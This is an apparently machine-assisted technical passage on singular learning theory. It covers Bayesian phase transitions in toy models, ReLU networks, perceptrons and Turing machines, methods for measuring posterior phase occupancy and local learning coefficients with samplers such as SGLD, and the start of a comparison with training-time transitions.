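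The population formula also omits an advantage of the pentagon phase. A pentagon solution can ignore any one of the six inputs, and the posterior concentrates on whichever choice has the lowest loss on the data set. The hexagon phase has no comparable choice. If the six losses vary almost independently, this advantage adds roughly 4 units to the pentagon's log odds at 600 samples.

### A missing factor of one half

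The calculation of 601 does not match the printed likelihood, which is

$$p(x\mid w)\propto\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|x-f(x,w)\|^2\right).$$

The negative log likelihood is therefore half the squared error, plus a constant. Chen and colleagues explain that they drop terms that do not depend on $w$, but their loss also omits the factor of $\frac12$ on the squared error, which does depend on $w$. All the losses in the table are thus twice what this likelihood implies.

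The factor leaves $\lambda$ unchanged but halves $\Delta L$ to −0.010275. Solving the crossing equation again with the same $\Delta c$ gives a crossing at about 1,320. Treating the factor as an inverse temperature of $\frac12$ instead would double the original crossing to 1,202. Both predictions are far above the observed range of 600 to 700.

According to the appendix on sampling, the experiments used the printed likelihood, which includes the factor. If so, the corrected formula favours the pentagon by about 330 to 1 at 650 samples, but the measured shares at that size were close to equal. If the program used the squared error without the factor, the original prediction applies and agrees with the samples.

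Checking the line of code that defines the sampler's log likelihood would settle the question. Chen and colleagues link to the code from the paper's web page. Neubauer and Assis report reproducing the paper's results but give no details of the posterior sampling. Until someone checks the code, the agreement between 601 and the observed switch is unconfirmed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the sampler did use the factor. At a sample size of 1,000, the formula without it predicts about two pentagons among 3,000 posterior samples and almost certainly no $5^+$-gons. In the run that Chen and colleagues display at this sample size, the pentagons form a visible minor cluster and a few $5^+$-gons appear. The factor halves the loss differences, which makes such minor phases more common. But an unusual data set could have the same effect, so this one run doesn't settle whether the sampler used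 the factor.

A discrepancy in position does not rule out the factor either, because the constant $\Delta c$ omits some terms. To put the crossing at 650 with the factor included, $\Delta c$ would have to be about −3.0 instead of 2.75, a change of −5.8. The omitted terms are large enough to produce this change. The hexagon's three extra quadratic directions contribute −2.8, and the steepness of the loss, calculated from the Hessians of the two solutions, contributes another −4.3 when the factor is included. The space available to the pentagon's unused parameters also changes the total, by an amount that depends on $n$.

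Without the factor, the first two terms still total −6.0. Each unit moves the crossing by roughly 55 samples, so including these terms would make it hundreds of samples earlier. Accounting for which input the pentagon ignores would delay it. The closeness of 601 to the observed range is therefore weak evidence that the working formula can locate a transition, whichever likelihood the sampler used. The experiment better supports the order of the phases, with the simpler pentagon leading first and the more accurate hexagon later.

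### A transition that never becomes global

The $5^+$-gon has a lower loss than the pentagon and a higher learning coefficient, so their free energies also cross. The printed losses give $\Delta L=-0.00694$, with $\Delta\lambda=1.5$ and $\Delta c=0.003$, so the crossing is at about 1,594 samples. By then the hexagon has had the most posterior mass for almost a thousand samples, and the pentagon and the $5^+$-gon each have about six billionths of the total.

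The $5^+$-gon is not the preferred solution at any sample size. It has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so only the prior term can favour it. The prior term gives it an advantage of 2.75 units, which the hexagon's lower loss outweighs after about 202 samples, when the pentagon is still preferred to both. On the diagram of loss against coefficient, the $5^+$-gon lies directly above the hexagon, so it cannot be a corner of the lower edge.

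A local transition like this is hard to observe by sampling, because a correct sampler would almost never visit either phase and an incorrect one might visit them far too often. When Chen and colleagues tried 4,000 samples, most of their chains started in the $5^+$-gon phase and rarely left it, so the measured shares depended mainly on where the chains had started. An analyst who trusted those shares would have concluded that the $5^+$-gon had become a leading phase, although the formula gives the hexagon practically all the mass. Training runs can also move from the pentagon to the $5^+$-gon, so a Bayesian counterpart to a training transition may exist only between phases with negligible mass.

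## Other small models where the transition can be computed or observed

In the polygon model, the sample size varied and the true distribution stayed fixed. A transition can also occur when the true distribution varies, because the loss of every phase depends on it. Liam Carroll studied this case in his 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. According to his research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, the thesis shows both first-order and second-order transitions in the posteriors of simple ReLU networks.

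### Rotating the true function until one unit is spare

The networks have two inputs and one layer of hidden units. In the first experiment the model has two units, and the true function is

$$f_\theta(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta-\tfrac13\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}\left(-x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta-\tfrac13\right).$$

As $\theta$ rises from 0 to $\pi/2$, the two weight vectors rotate towards each other. At $\pi/2$ they coincide, and one unit with doubled weights computes the same function.

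To define the phases, Carroll multiplied each unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight, which removes the scaling symmetry of ReLU units. In the two-unit phase, both rescaled vectors have length about 1. In the one-unit phase, one has length about 2 and the other is close to zero. He sampled the posterior with NUTS under a standard Gaussian prior and averaged four trials of 20,000 samples at each angle.

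The two-unit phase held more mass until $\theta$ reached about 1.26 radians, or 72 degrees. At larger angles the one-unit phase held more, although it contains an exact solution only at 90 degrees. More samples fell outside both phases at intermediate angles, so 1.26 is approximate.

An inexact phase can dominate the posterior because its error can be small. Let $a=\pi/2-\theta$. A single unit placed midway between the two true units makes errors only in the thin wedge where one true unit is active and the other is not. The wedge's width and the size of the error are both proportional to $a$, so the mean squared error is proportional to $a^3$. For inputs distributed uniformly over the square $[-1,1]^2$, as in the experiment, it is about $a^3/12$, which is 0.0025 at $\theta=1.26$ and six times as much at $\theta=1$.

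At the crossing, $n$ times this error balances a reduction of order $\log n$ in the complexity term, so the critical distance from $\pi/2$ shrinks roughly like $(\log n/n)^{1/3}$. Ten times as much data should about halve this distance. The value 1.26 therefore depends on the experiment's sample size and would move towards $\pi/2$ with more data.

Strictly speaking, singular learning theory doesn't define a learning coefficient here, because the loss of a ReLU network isn't analytic. Carroll instead used an upper bound that Watanabe had proved, which replaces $\lambda$ with half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function. That network has nine parameters when $\theta<\pi/2$ and five when $\theta=\pi/2$, so the coefficient of $\log n$ in the bound drops from 4.5 to 2.5. This agrees with the direction of the result, but the bound applies to the free energy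 of the whole model and doesn't give the local free energy of either phase.

The exponent of the near-optimal volume is still defined without analyticity, and we can compute it by hand at $\theta=\pi/2$. The one-unit solution uses five parameters, one of which is free because of the scaling symmetry, leaving four constrained. The spare unit adds nothing to the exponent, since a sufficiently negative bias keeps it off for every input in the square. The exponent is therefore $4/2=2$.

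In the two-unit solution, the loss again grows quadratically in the same four combinations of parameters. Two more parameters control the separation between the units' boundaries. By the same wedge argument, moving the boundaries apart by a distance $\delta$ increases the loss by only about $\delta^3$, so each of these two parameters adds $1/3$ to the exponent. The total is $2+2/3$.

At a thousand samples, a difference of $2/3$ favours the one-unit phase by a factor of about 100, while the difference between nine and five parameters would suggest a factor of a million. Carroll found almost no mass in the two-unit phase at $\pi/2$, which is consistent with either factor.

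At $\pi/2$, the smallest value of $\frac12\|w\|^2$ is 2.11 in both phases, so the parameters closest to the origin in each phase have equal prior density. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the Gaussian prior favours an unused unit because it is centred at zero. Carroll also saw the same behaviour with a wider prior, but his Markov chains became unstable under it, so this check adds little.

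### First-order and second-order transitions

Physicists call a transition first-order if the slope of the free energy jumps as some quantity varies, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps. The switch between the one-unit and two-unit phases resembles a first-order transition, because one minimum of the free energy falls below another. At finite $n$ the total free energy is smooth, so its slope jumps only when we approximate it by the lowest local free energy.

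Carroll's second-order transitions include cases where two phases merge and cases where a phase appears or disappears. One of his examples has a single parameter and the excess loss

$$K(w)=(w+1-\theta)^2(w-1+\theta)^4.$$

For $\theta<1$, the minima at $-(1-\theta)$ and $1-\theta$ have learning coefficients of $1/2$ and $1/4$. At $\theta=1$ they merge, the loss becomes $w^6$, and the coefficient is $1/6$. In samples from the posterior, the two peaks would blend before $\theta$ reaches 1, because the posterior for $w^6$ has a width of order $n^{-1/6}$, which is 0.32 at $n=1000$.

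His second experiment has three hidden units. The true weight vectors point in directions 120 degrees apart, each unit has a bias of $-1/3$, and one vector is multiplied by a factor $\vartheta$ that runs from 1 to 3. At $\vartheta=1$ the vectors add up to zero, which allows a second exact solution. Write $u_i$ for the input to unit $i$, including its bias. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)+u$ and the three $u_i$ add up to $-1$,

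$$\sum_{i=1}^3\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)=\sum_{i=1}^3\mathrm{ReLU}(-u_i)-1.$$

A network with all three units reversed and an output bias of $-1$ therefore computes the same function. In the reversed network, all three units are active in the central region, where their slopes cancel.

The posterior preferred the original orientation at $\vartheta=1$, although both are exact. It never preferred the reversed phase, so there was no first-order transition. The reversed phase had some posterior mass at first but none by about $\vartheta=2$, because the reversed units fit the stretched function poorly. Carroll calls this disappearance a second-order transition, using the term more loosely than physicists do. A phase that is never preferred contributes little to the total free energy, and its disappearance need not cause a jump in any derivative of that free energy.

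At $\vartheta=1$, the two solutions have equal losses. Each has 13 parameters, of which the scaling symmetries free three, so both have a learning coefficient of $(13-3)/2=5$. Comparing only losses and learning coefficients would therefore predict a tie, and the preference depends on the constant factors. One of these is the prior density, which the output bias of $-1$ in the reversed network lowers by a factor of 1.6 under the standard Gaussian. The others depend on how steeply the loss rises around each solution. In a simpler version of the problem, Carroll found that the preference depends strongly on the error in the central region relative to the rest of the input space.

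### A perceptron with binary weights

Physicists had calculated an abrupt Bayesian transition three decades earlier, in a different limit. A perceptron outputs the sign of the inner product of its weights and its input. Suppose it has $N$ weights, each $+1$ or $-1$, and learns from random inputs that a teacher perceptron of the same kind labels without noise. With a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform over the weight vectors that classify every example correctly, and a Gibbs learner picks one of them at random.

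Let $n=\alpha N$, so that $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight. If a fraction $x$ of a candidate's weights differ from the teacher's, its error rate for large $N$ is

$$\epsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos(1-2x).$$

There are about $e^{Ns}$ such candidates, where $s=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$ is their entropy per weight. Each one classifies all $\alpha N$ examples correctly with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{\alpha N}$. The expected number that remain is therefore

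$$e^{N[s+\alpha\log(1-\epsilon)]}.$$

Candidates that differ from the teacher in many weights are more numerous, so the entropy term favours them. The error term removes them as examples accumulate. The last two columns of the table give the exponent per weight.

| Error rate | Wrong weights | Entropy $s$ | Exponent at $\alpha=1$ | Exponent at $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.000 | −0.347 |
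| 40% | 35% | 0.645 | 0.134 | −0.122 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.509 | 0.152 | −0.026 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.315 | 0.092 | −0.020 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.115 | 0.010 | −0.043 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, the expected number of consistent candidates with an error rate near 30% is about four million, compared with one correct candidate. The exponents for wrong candidates are all negative once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.448, so at $\alpha=1.5$ only the teacher's weights remain for large $N$.

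The true transition comes earlier than the average over data sets suggests, because a few unusual data sets leave a very large number of wrong candidates and dominate the average. In 1990, Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung calculated the behaviour for a typical data set with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They found that the Gibbs learner jumps from an error rate of about 26% to perfect generalisation near $\alpha=1.245$.

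The jump depends on the weights being discrete. Changing one weight out of 100 gives an error rate of about 6%, so no other candidate lies very close to the teacher. If the weights can take any real values, candidates exist at every distance from the teacher, and the volume of those with an error rate below $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^N$. The same counting argument gives a typical error rate of about $N/n$, which falls smoothly as the number of examples $n$ grows.

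This limit differs from the one in singular learning theory, where the number of parameters is fixed, only $n$ grows, and the competing terms are $n\Delta L$ and $\Delta\lambda\log n$. In the perceptron, $N$ and $n$ grow together, both competing terms are proportional to $N$, and no $\log n$ term appears. The learning coefficient plays no part, because a single weight vector with prior probability $2^{-N}$ has no surrounding volume to shrink. The working formula also doesn't apply to the wrong candidates, because one mistake gives a candidate a likelihood of zero, which makes its population loss infinite.

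The system's growth also explains why this transition is sharp. Near $\alpha=1.245$, each new example multiplies the number of remaining wrong candidates by about 0.67 on a typical data set. The teacher's share of the posterior therefore rises from 10% to 90% over about 11 examples, whatever $N$ is. Those 11 examples are 9% of the number needed to reach the transition when $N=100$ and 0.9% when $N=1{,}000$.

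Watanabe points out that physicists can take this limit when a learning machine has a homogeneous structure, such as the inner product of weights and input. The perceptron has this structure. Its transition shows that Bayesian learning can be abrupt, but it doesn't test the tradeoff between loss and learning coefficient.

### Choosing between Turing machines

Programs are discrete too, but they can be placed in a continuous parameter space. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) do this for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

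Murfet and Troiani replace each table entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A fixed universal machine simulates the program for a set number of steps, sampling from the relevant distribution each time it reads the table. With $|\Sigma|$ symbols and $|Q|$ states, the parameter space has $|\Sigma||Q|(|\Sigma|+|Q|)$ dimensions, which is 16 for two symbols and two states. Ordinary programs are the corners of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on one entry. The data are inputs labelled 0 or 1, and slight smoothing keeps every predicted probability above zero.

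Near a correct program, the excess loss stays within constant multiples of the polynomial

$$H(w)=\sum_x q(x)\,p(\text{wrong output}\mid x,w)^2,$$

so $\lambda$ is well defined here, unlike in the ReLU networks. It depends on how misreadings of the table affect the output. To second order, $H$ depends on how many ways a single misreading of each entry can spoil the output on each input. If no misreading of an entry can affect the output, that entry adds nothing to $\lambda$. If two entries affect separate sets of inputs, their cross term in the Hessian is zero.

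For example, the outputs of two correct programs might each depend on two entries, misread with probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$. In program A, each entry matters for half of the inputs, so $H$ is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and $\lambda=1$. Program B has a form of error correction and fails only if it misreads both entries, so $H$ is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. More generally, if no single misreading can change a program's output, $H$ has no terms below fourth order and $\lambda$ is at most $d/4$, half the value for a regular model.

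The two programs make identical predictions, so they have the same empirical loss on every data set. The random differences in loss that moved the crossing in the polygon model are therefore zero here, and posterior probability shifts toward the program with the lower $\lambda$ as the sample grows.

Lower-order terms can still change the odds considerably. At a thousand samples, the difference in $\lambda$ alone gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of program B. Including the $\log\log n$ term raises these to about 220 to 1, ignoring any difference in the constants. Murfet and Troiani expect such terms to matter particularly for programs, and describe the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory.

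A switch with growing $n$ can occur when one of the programs is wrong. Murfet and Troiani note that a wrong program can lead at small or moderate $n$ if it fits well on average and has a low $\lambda$. For a rough example, suppose the smoothing gives each label a 1% chance of being flipped, and the wrong program fails on 1% of inputs. Its loss is then higher by

$$0.01\times0.98\times\log 99=0.045.$$

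If the wrong program's coefficient is 4 and the correct program's is 8, the crossing equation with equal constants gives $n_c\approx560$. The posterior would favour the wrong program even after the data included five or six inputs on which that program fails.

This estimate assumes that the wrong program is a local minimum of the loss. If giving some other table entry a small probability would correct the program's mistakes, the loss falls in that direction, and the program isn't the best parameter in its phase.

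### Program length and the learning coefficient

Program length is a more familiar measure of simplicity than $\lambda$, but it cannot distinguish these Turing machines because their tables are all the same size. The two measures are connected in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program. It assigns a binary string $z$ the probability $M(z)$ that a universal machine fed with random bits outputs a string beginning with $z$. A program of $\ell$ bits contributes $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count most.

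*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that this sum contains the marginal likelihood of any computable Bayesian model that meets certain conditions, such as having finitely many possible outcomes, each with a probability bounded away from zero. The difficulty is finding one program that works for every sample size.

Their program uses random bits to choose a small cell of the parameter space, with probability given by the prior, and generates data from the parameter at the cell's centre. As it generates more samples, it moves to smaller cells inside the current one, fast enough that the error in the log likelihood of the $t$-th sample is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to less than $\pi^2/6$, so the program's output probability stays within a factor of 5.2 of the marginal likelihood $Z_n$ for all $n$. So for any string of $n$ samples, $-\log M$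 is at most the model's free energy $F_n$ plus a constant. Under the conditions for Watanabe's expansion, the learning coefficient is the coefficient of $\log n$ in this upper bound.

The constant can be large because it includes the length of the program that describes the model. A 1,000-bit description adds 693 nats, about as much as $\lambda\log n$ when $\lambda = 50$ and $n = 10^6$. All phases of one model share this description, so its length doesn't affect which phase dominates.

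Since $Z_n$ is a sum over phases, $-\log M$ is also at most the lowest local free energy plus a constant. The phase that gives the tightest bound changes as $n$ grows, just as the posterior's leading phase does. But $M$ need not have a transition where the model has one, because this is only an upper bound and some program outside the model may predict the data much better.

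## How to check a predicted transition by sampling the posterior

The working formula predicts each phase's share of the posterior at every sample size. An analyst can test the prediction by drawing samples from the posterior and counting how many fall in each phase. The main difficulty is that samplers rarely move between phases, so the counts may reflect only where the sampler started.

### Measuring occupancy

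The analyst should choose the rule for assigning samples to phases before drawing any samples, because a rule chosen afterwards can be adjusted until the counts agree with the theory. The rule must also allow for the spread of the posterior around each solution. Chen and colleagues counted positive biases in the six-input toy autoencoder, but this works poorly for the square, whose four used biases are exactly zero, because a slight perturbation makes some of them positive. In the four-input version, they therefore counted only corners.

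The next steps are to choose sample sizes on both sides of the predicted crossing, generate several data sets at each size, and run several chains on each data set, with some starting in each phase. Labeling every sample by phase then gives each phase's average share, which can be plotted against the predicted curve.

The error bars should come from the variation between data sets. Near a sharp transition, one phase holds nearly all the posterior mass on some data sets and almost none on others. If its average share is 50%, the standard error with ten data sets is about 16 percentage points, no matter how many posterior samples are drawn for each. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 100 data sets.

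Samples that fit no phase should be plotted as a separate curve. If their share is large near the crossing, the list of phases may be incomplete, or the posterior may be too spread out for the formula to apply. Some of the labelled samples are also worth inspecting, as in the polygon experiment.

### Why chains get stuck

Most samplers move in small steps, so a chain usually has to pass through parameters that fit the data badly to get from one phase to another. In the earlier one-parameter example, phases A and B meet at $w=0$, where the loss is about 1. At 1,911 samples, where the transition is predicted, the posterior density at $w=0$ is lower than at either minimum by a factor of about $e^{1911}$, so no chain that moves in small steps will cross in a feasible run.

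Suppose six chains start at points drawn uniformly from the whole interval, and each stays in the phase where it started. Phase A covers half of the interval, so on average half of the chains will be in A at every sample size.

| Samples | True share of A | Average share from stuck chains |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 76% | 50% |
| 1,911 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 50% |

At 1,911 samples the average is correct by coincidence, so an analyst who sampled only near the predicted crossing would think the theory was confirmed and miss the error that sampling far from the crossing would reveal.

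Chains that cross between phases only occasionally are also less informative than their length suggests. If two phases have equal mass and a chain leaves each one after 1,000 iterations on average, a run of 5,000 iterations gives about as much information about each phase's share of the mass as five independent draws. The estimated share then has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

To detect stuck chains, Chen and colleagues plotted each sample's loss and phase label in order and checked that every chain visited each phase that any other chain had found. This check exposed the failure at 4,000 samples in the polygon experiment, but it can't reveal a phase that every chain missed. Starting chains in each known phase also helps detect stuck chains, because chains that mix well have the same share of samples in a given phase wherever they start.

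### Replica exchange

Replica exchange, also called exchange Monte Carlo or parallel tempering, runs copies of the chain at several inverse temperatures between 0 and 1. At low $\beta$ the tempered posterior is close to the prior, so those copies move freely. Every so often, neighbouring copies propose to swap their parameters. *Bayesian Inference for Small-Angle Scattering Data* (2023) gives the probability of accepting a swap, which in the notation used here is

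$$\min\left[1,\ \exp\big(n(\beta_{l+1}-\beta_l)(L_n(w_{l+1})-L_n(w_l))\big)\right].$$

A swap that gives the colder copy (the one with the higher $\beta$) the lower loss is always accepted. Any other swap is accepted with a probability chosen to leave every tempered posterior unchanged. A state can therefore move to a hotter copy, cross from one phase to the other there, and return to $\beta=1$.

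In the one-parameter example with 1,911 samples, the barrier is only 5 units high at $\beta=0.0026$, and a chain crosses it easily. The computation goes into running the copies at intermediate temperatures. *Fast Bayesian Deconvolution using Simple Reversible Jump Moves* (2020) states that large temperature gaps impede swaps between copies. Within a phase, the total loss at inverse temperature $\beta$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt\lambda/\beta$. For 30% of swaps to be accepted, neighbouring values of $\log\beta$ can differ by only about $1.5/\sqrt\lambda$. Covering the range from $n\beta=1$ to $n\beta=600$ therefore takes about a dozen temperatures for $\lambda=7$ and about 140 for $\lambda=1{,}000$.

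A sharp transition creates a worse problem. The simpler phase A dominates at intermediate temperatures, so a state in the complex phase B is unlikely to pass through them. B's share is smallest where $n\beta=R$. In the example with $R=50$ and $\Delta\lambda=1$, that minimum is still 5%, which is enough for states to pass through. With $\Delta\lambda=10$, it is about $2\times10^{-13}$, so almost no states pass through and the occupancy at $\beta=1$ again depends on where the copies started. Replica exchange therefore works best for gradual transitions and can fail for the abrupt ones that interest researchers most.

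For large data sets, *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) describes a version with one hot and one cold chain. Both use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data and adds noise to each step. The swap rule uses the total loss, which is hard to estimate from a small batch. If the loss on individual examples has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of the total over a million examples from a batch of 500 has a standard deviation of about 45,000. The swaps therefore require either the loss on all the data or a correction for this noise.

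### Estimating each phase's free energy separately

If chains can't cross, the analyst can confine them to one phase at a time and compare the phases' free energies. Thermodynamic integration does this by averaging the total loss at a series of temperatures. *Bayesian Hamiltonian Selection in X-ray Photoelectron Spectroscopy* (2018) uses it for whole models, and the same identity holds for a single phase:

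$$F_{n,\alpha} = v_\alpha + \int_0^1 \big\langle nL_n(w)\big\rangle_{\beta,\alpha}\,d\beta.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the tempered posterior within phase $\alpha$, and $v_\alpha$ is minus the logarithm of the phase's prior mass. The chain stays in the phase by rejecting every move that would leave it. Each phase's occupancy is then proportional to $e^{-F_{n,\alpha}}$. In the one-parameter example at 1,911 samples, both phases have a free energy of 4.59, so a separate run in each would give the correct occupancy of 50% per phase without any crossings between them.

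For $\beta$ well above $1/n$, the average total loss is about $nL+\lambda/\beta$. Integrating this over $\beta$ from $1/n$ to 1 gives $nL+\lambda\log n$, which matches the working formula. Every tenfold range of $\beta$ contributes the same amount to $\lambda\log n$, about 16 units when $\lambda=7$, so the temperatures should be evenly spaced in $\log\beta$ over this range.

The method needs a full set of temperatures for every phase and data set, and its absolute errors must be small. At 600 samples, a 1% error in the complexity term is 0.45 when $\lambda=7$ but 6.4 when $\lambda=100$, which is enough to change the odds by a factor of 600. Chains can also get stuck in one part of a phase. If a phase consists of separate symmetric copies and the chain explores only one, the analyst has to add the mass of the others.

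Watanabe's WBIC takes less computation because it needs samples only at the temperature $\beta=1/\log n$. According to Lau and colleagues, a local version has the right leading terms but also a random term of order $\sqrt{\lambda\log n/2}$. This term vanishes around a quadratic minimum but not in general. For $\lambda=7$ and 600 samples, it could reach about 5, enough to turn even odds into 100 to 1.

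### What a local SGLD estimate measures

Most published estimates of the local learning coefficient come from a different kind of sampling. Lau and colleagues start a chain at a solution $w^*$ and hold it nearby with a Gaussian penalty. The chain samples from

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n},$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

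Near a minimum, the tempered posterior has an average excess loss of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. To draw the samples, SGLD repeats the update

$$\Delta w=-\frac\epsilon2\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ examples and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

A quadratic loss illustrates the effect of the penalty. A direction in which the loss is $\frac a2w^2$ should add $1/2$ to the coefficient, but the estimator gives

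$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

With 1,000 samples, $n\beta$ is about 145. If $\gamma=1$, a direction with $a=0.007$ adds only half of what it should to the LLC estimate, and flatter directions add less. If $\gamma=100$, the same happens at $a=0.7$. Lau and colleagues recommend values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. They conjecture that the estimator converges to the LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but leave the conditions and proof to future work.

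This procedure cannot measure occupancy because it keeps the chain near one solution and subtracts that solution's loss. The estimate therefore contains no information about the phase's total mass or about other phases, and it can be just as accurate for a solution with a negligible share of the posterior as for the leading one. It supplies a value of $\lambda$ for the free energy formula, but the predicted switch still needs a separate test. The LLC curves that researchers plot for transformers have the same limitation.

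### How the estimator fails

Negative estimates occur when the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than $w^*$. With 1,000 data points, a chain that moves to a region where the loss is 0.05 lower reduces the estimate by about 7. Chen and colleagues obtained negative values at highly degenerate squares when they used one step size for every checkpoint (a saved set of parameters from a training run). For their table of known solutions, they tuned the step size for each group of solutions with similar losses, using values from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. They also discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the sampled parameters had a lower loss than the solution.

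The remaining estimates were still imprecise. For the $5^+$-gon, the estimate was 9.9 instead of the exact 8.5, an error that changes the free energy by 9 units at 600 samples. The estimates ranked most solutions sensibly, but the errors were too large to locate a crossing.

The step size is the most important setting, according to Lau and colleagues. If it is too small, the chain spreads out too slowly and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. The loss should rise from its starting value and then level off. Only samples taken after it levels off should count. If the loss is still drifting slowly upward at the end, the estimate is probably too low.

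Lau and colleagues also compute the acceptance probability that a related sampler would assign to each step, and recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their advice on correcting the step size appears to be reversed. Larger steps lower the acceptance probability, so an average below this range is corrected by reducing the step size.

The theory also requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum, and many training checkpoints are not. If a checkpoint's loss is $\delta$ above a nearby minimum and the chain moves down to it, the estimate falls by about $n\beta\delta$. With a million samples, $\delta = 0.001$ lowers the estimate by about 72. A change in $\hat\lambda$ during a steep drop in loss may therefore come from the chain's descent. Estimates on plateaus are more reliable, although a plateau can be a saddle point with lower losses nearby.

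### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. These networks compute only linear functions, but their solutions are degenerate and have coefficients that can be calculated exactly. Lau and colleagues had found good agreement on such networks with up to 100 million parameters, but they compared estimates at random solutions with the lowest coefficient of any solution, which may be lower than the true local value. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose own coefficients they could compute.

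The main experiments used the most degenerate solutions of networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, with the first 90% discarded. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adjust the steps using recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the correct order. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest networks.

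The samplers' errors also depended on the type of solution. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient $\lambda$ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive versions overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Such errors can bias a predicted transition. For example, if SGLD underestimates $\lambda$ only for the simpler phase, $\Delta\lambda$ will be too large and the predicted switch too late.

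Nobody knows the correct learning coefficient for a real network, so it helps if a sampler fails visibly. When its step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD gives estimates far above the theoretical maximum of $d/2$ or fails to return a number. In a small language model, SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of a problem.

Standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed it. The success of local sampling on these networks is therefore an empirical finding. It may not extend to other architectures, because the coefficient in a deep linear network is always half the number of constrained directions. The benchmark includes no minimum like $w^4$, for which this rule gives the wrong coefficient. It also doesn't test movement between phases.

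### Checklist for a published claim

1. Did the researchers define the phases before sampling, and do they report the share of unassigned samples?
2. Did individual chains cross between the phases many times, and did chains from different starting points give the same shares?
3. If chains did not cross, did the researchers estimate each phase's free energy separately, with an error well below 1?
4. Do the error bars include variation between data sets?
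5. Does the predicted curve use the same likelihood, prior and temperature as the sampler, and did the researchers fix its constants before seeing the counts?
6. Do the measured shares agree with the prediction far from the crossing as well as near it?
7. If the coefficients are SGLD estimates, did the loss level off, and do the results hold for several step sizes and values of $\gamma$?
8. How many chains did the researchers discard because they diverged or gave negative estimates?
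9. Is each estimate taken at a local minimum, or at least on a plateau?
10. If the only evidence is a rising LLC curve, do the researchers avoid claiming that they observed a Bayesian phase transition?

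## How to compare a Bayesian transition with a transition during training

The last of the five steps is to train the model and compare its moves between plateaus with the posterior's transitions. Chen and colleagues did this for the toy autoencoder and proposed a general hypothesis about how the two relate.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" states the hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." If training moves from a plateau near solution α to one near solution β, then β should overtake α in posterior mass at some sample size. This can be a local transition, in which neither phase has the most posterior mass overall. A Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training, and the hypothesis doesn't predict when the training transition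 happens.

Chen and colleagues identify the learning coefficient as the main obstacle to a Bayesian antecedent. Training lowers the loss, so the first term of the crossing equation, $n\,\Delta L+\Delta\lambda\log n+\Delta c=0$, is negative, and at least one of the other terms must be positive. If the constants are equal, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ must rise when the loss falls.

The posterior can switch to a phase with a lower LLC if $\Delta c$ is large enough. Suppose a transition lowers the loss by 0.02 and the LLC by 1. For the posterior to switch at 100 samples, $\Delta c$ would have to be $2+4.6=6.6$, so the constants would favor α by a factor of about 740. A drop in the LLC is therefore evidence against an antecedent, but it can't rule one out until the constants are known. The constants depend on the prior, so the hypothesis is incomplete without one, and training without weight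 decay doesn't specify a prior.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy. Each phase's posterior mass starts at its prior mass, and with enough data β has more posterior mass than α because its loss is lower. So if the analyst draws α's region large enough to hold more prior mass than β's, the two posterior masses must cross at some sample size. For an antecedent to be meaningful, the analyst must choose the phases in advance, and the crossing must occur at a sample size where the posterior samples in each phase lie close to that phase's solution.

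### Training time is not sample size

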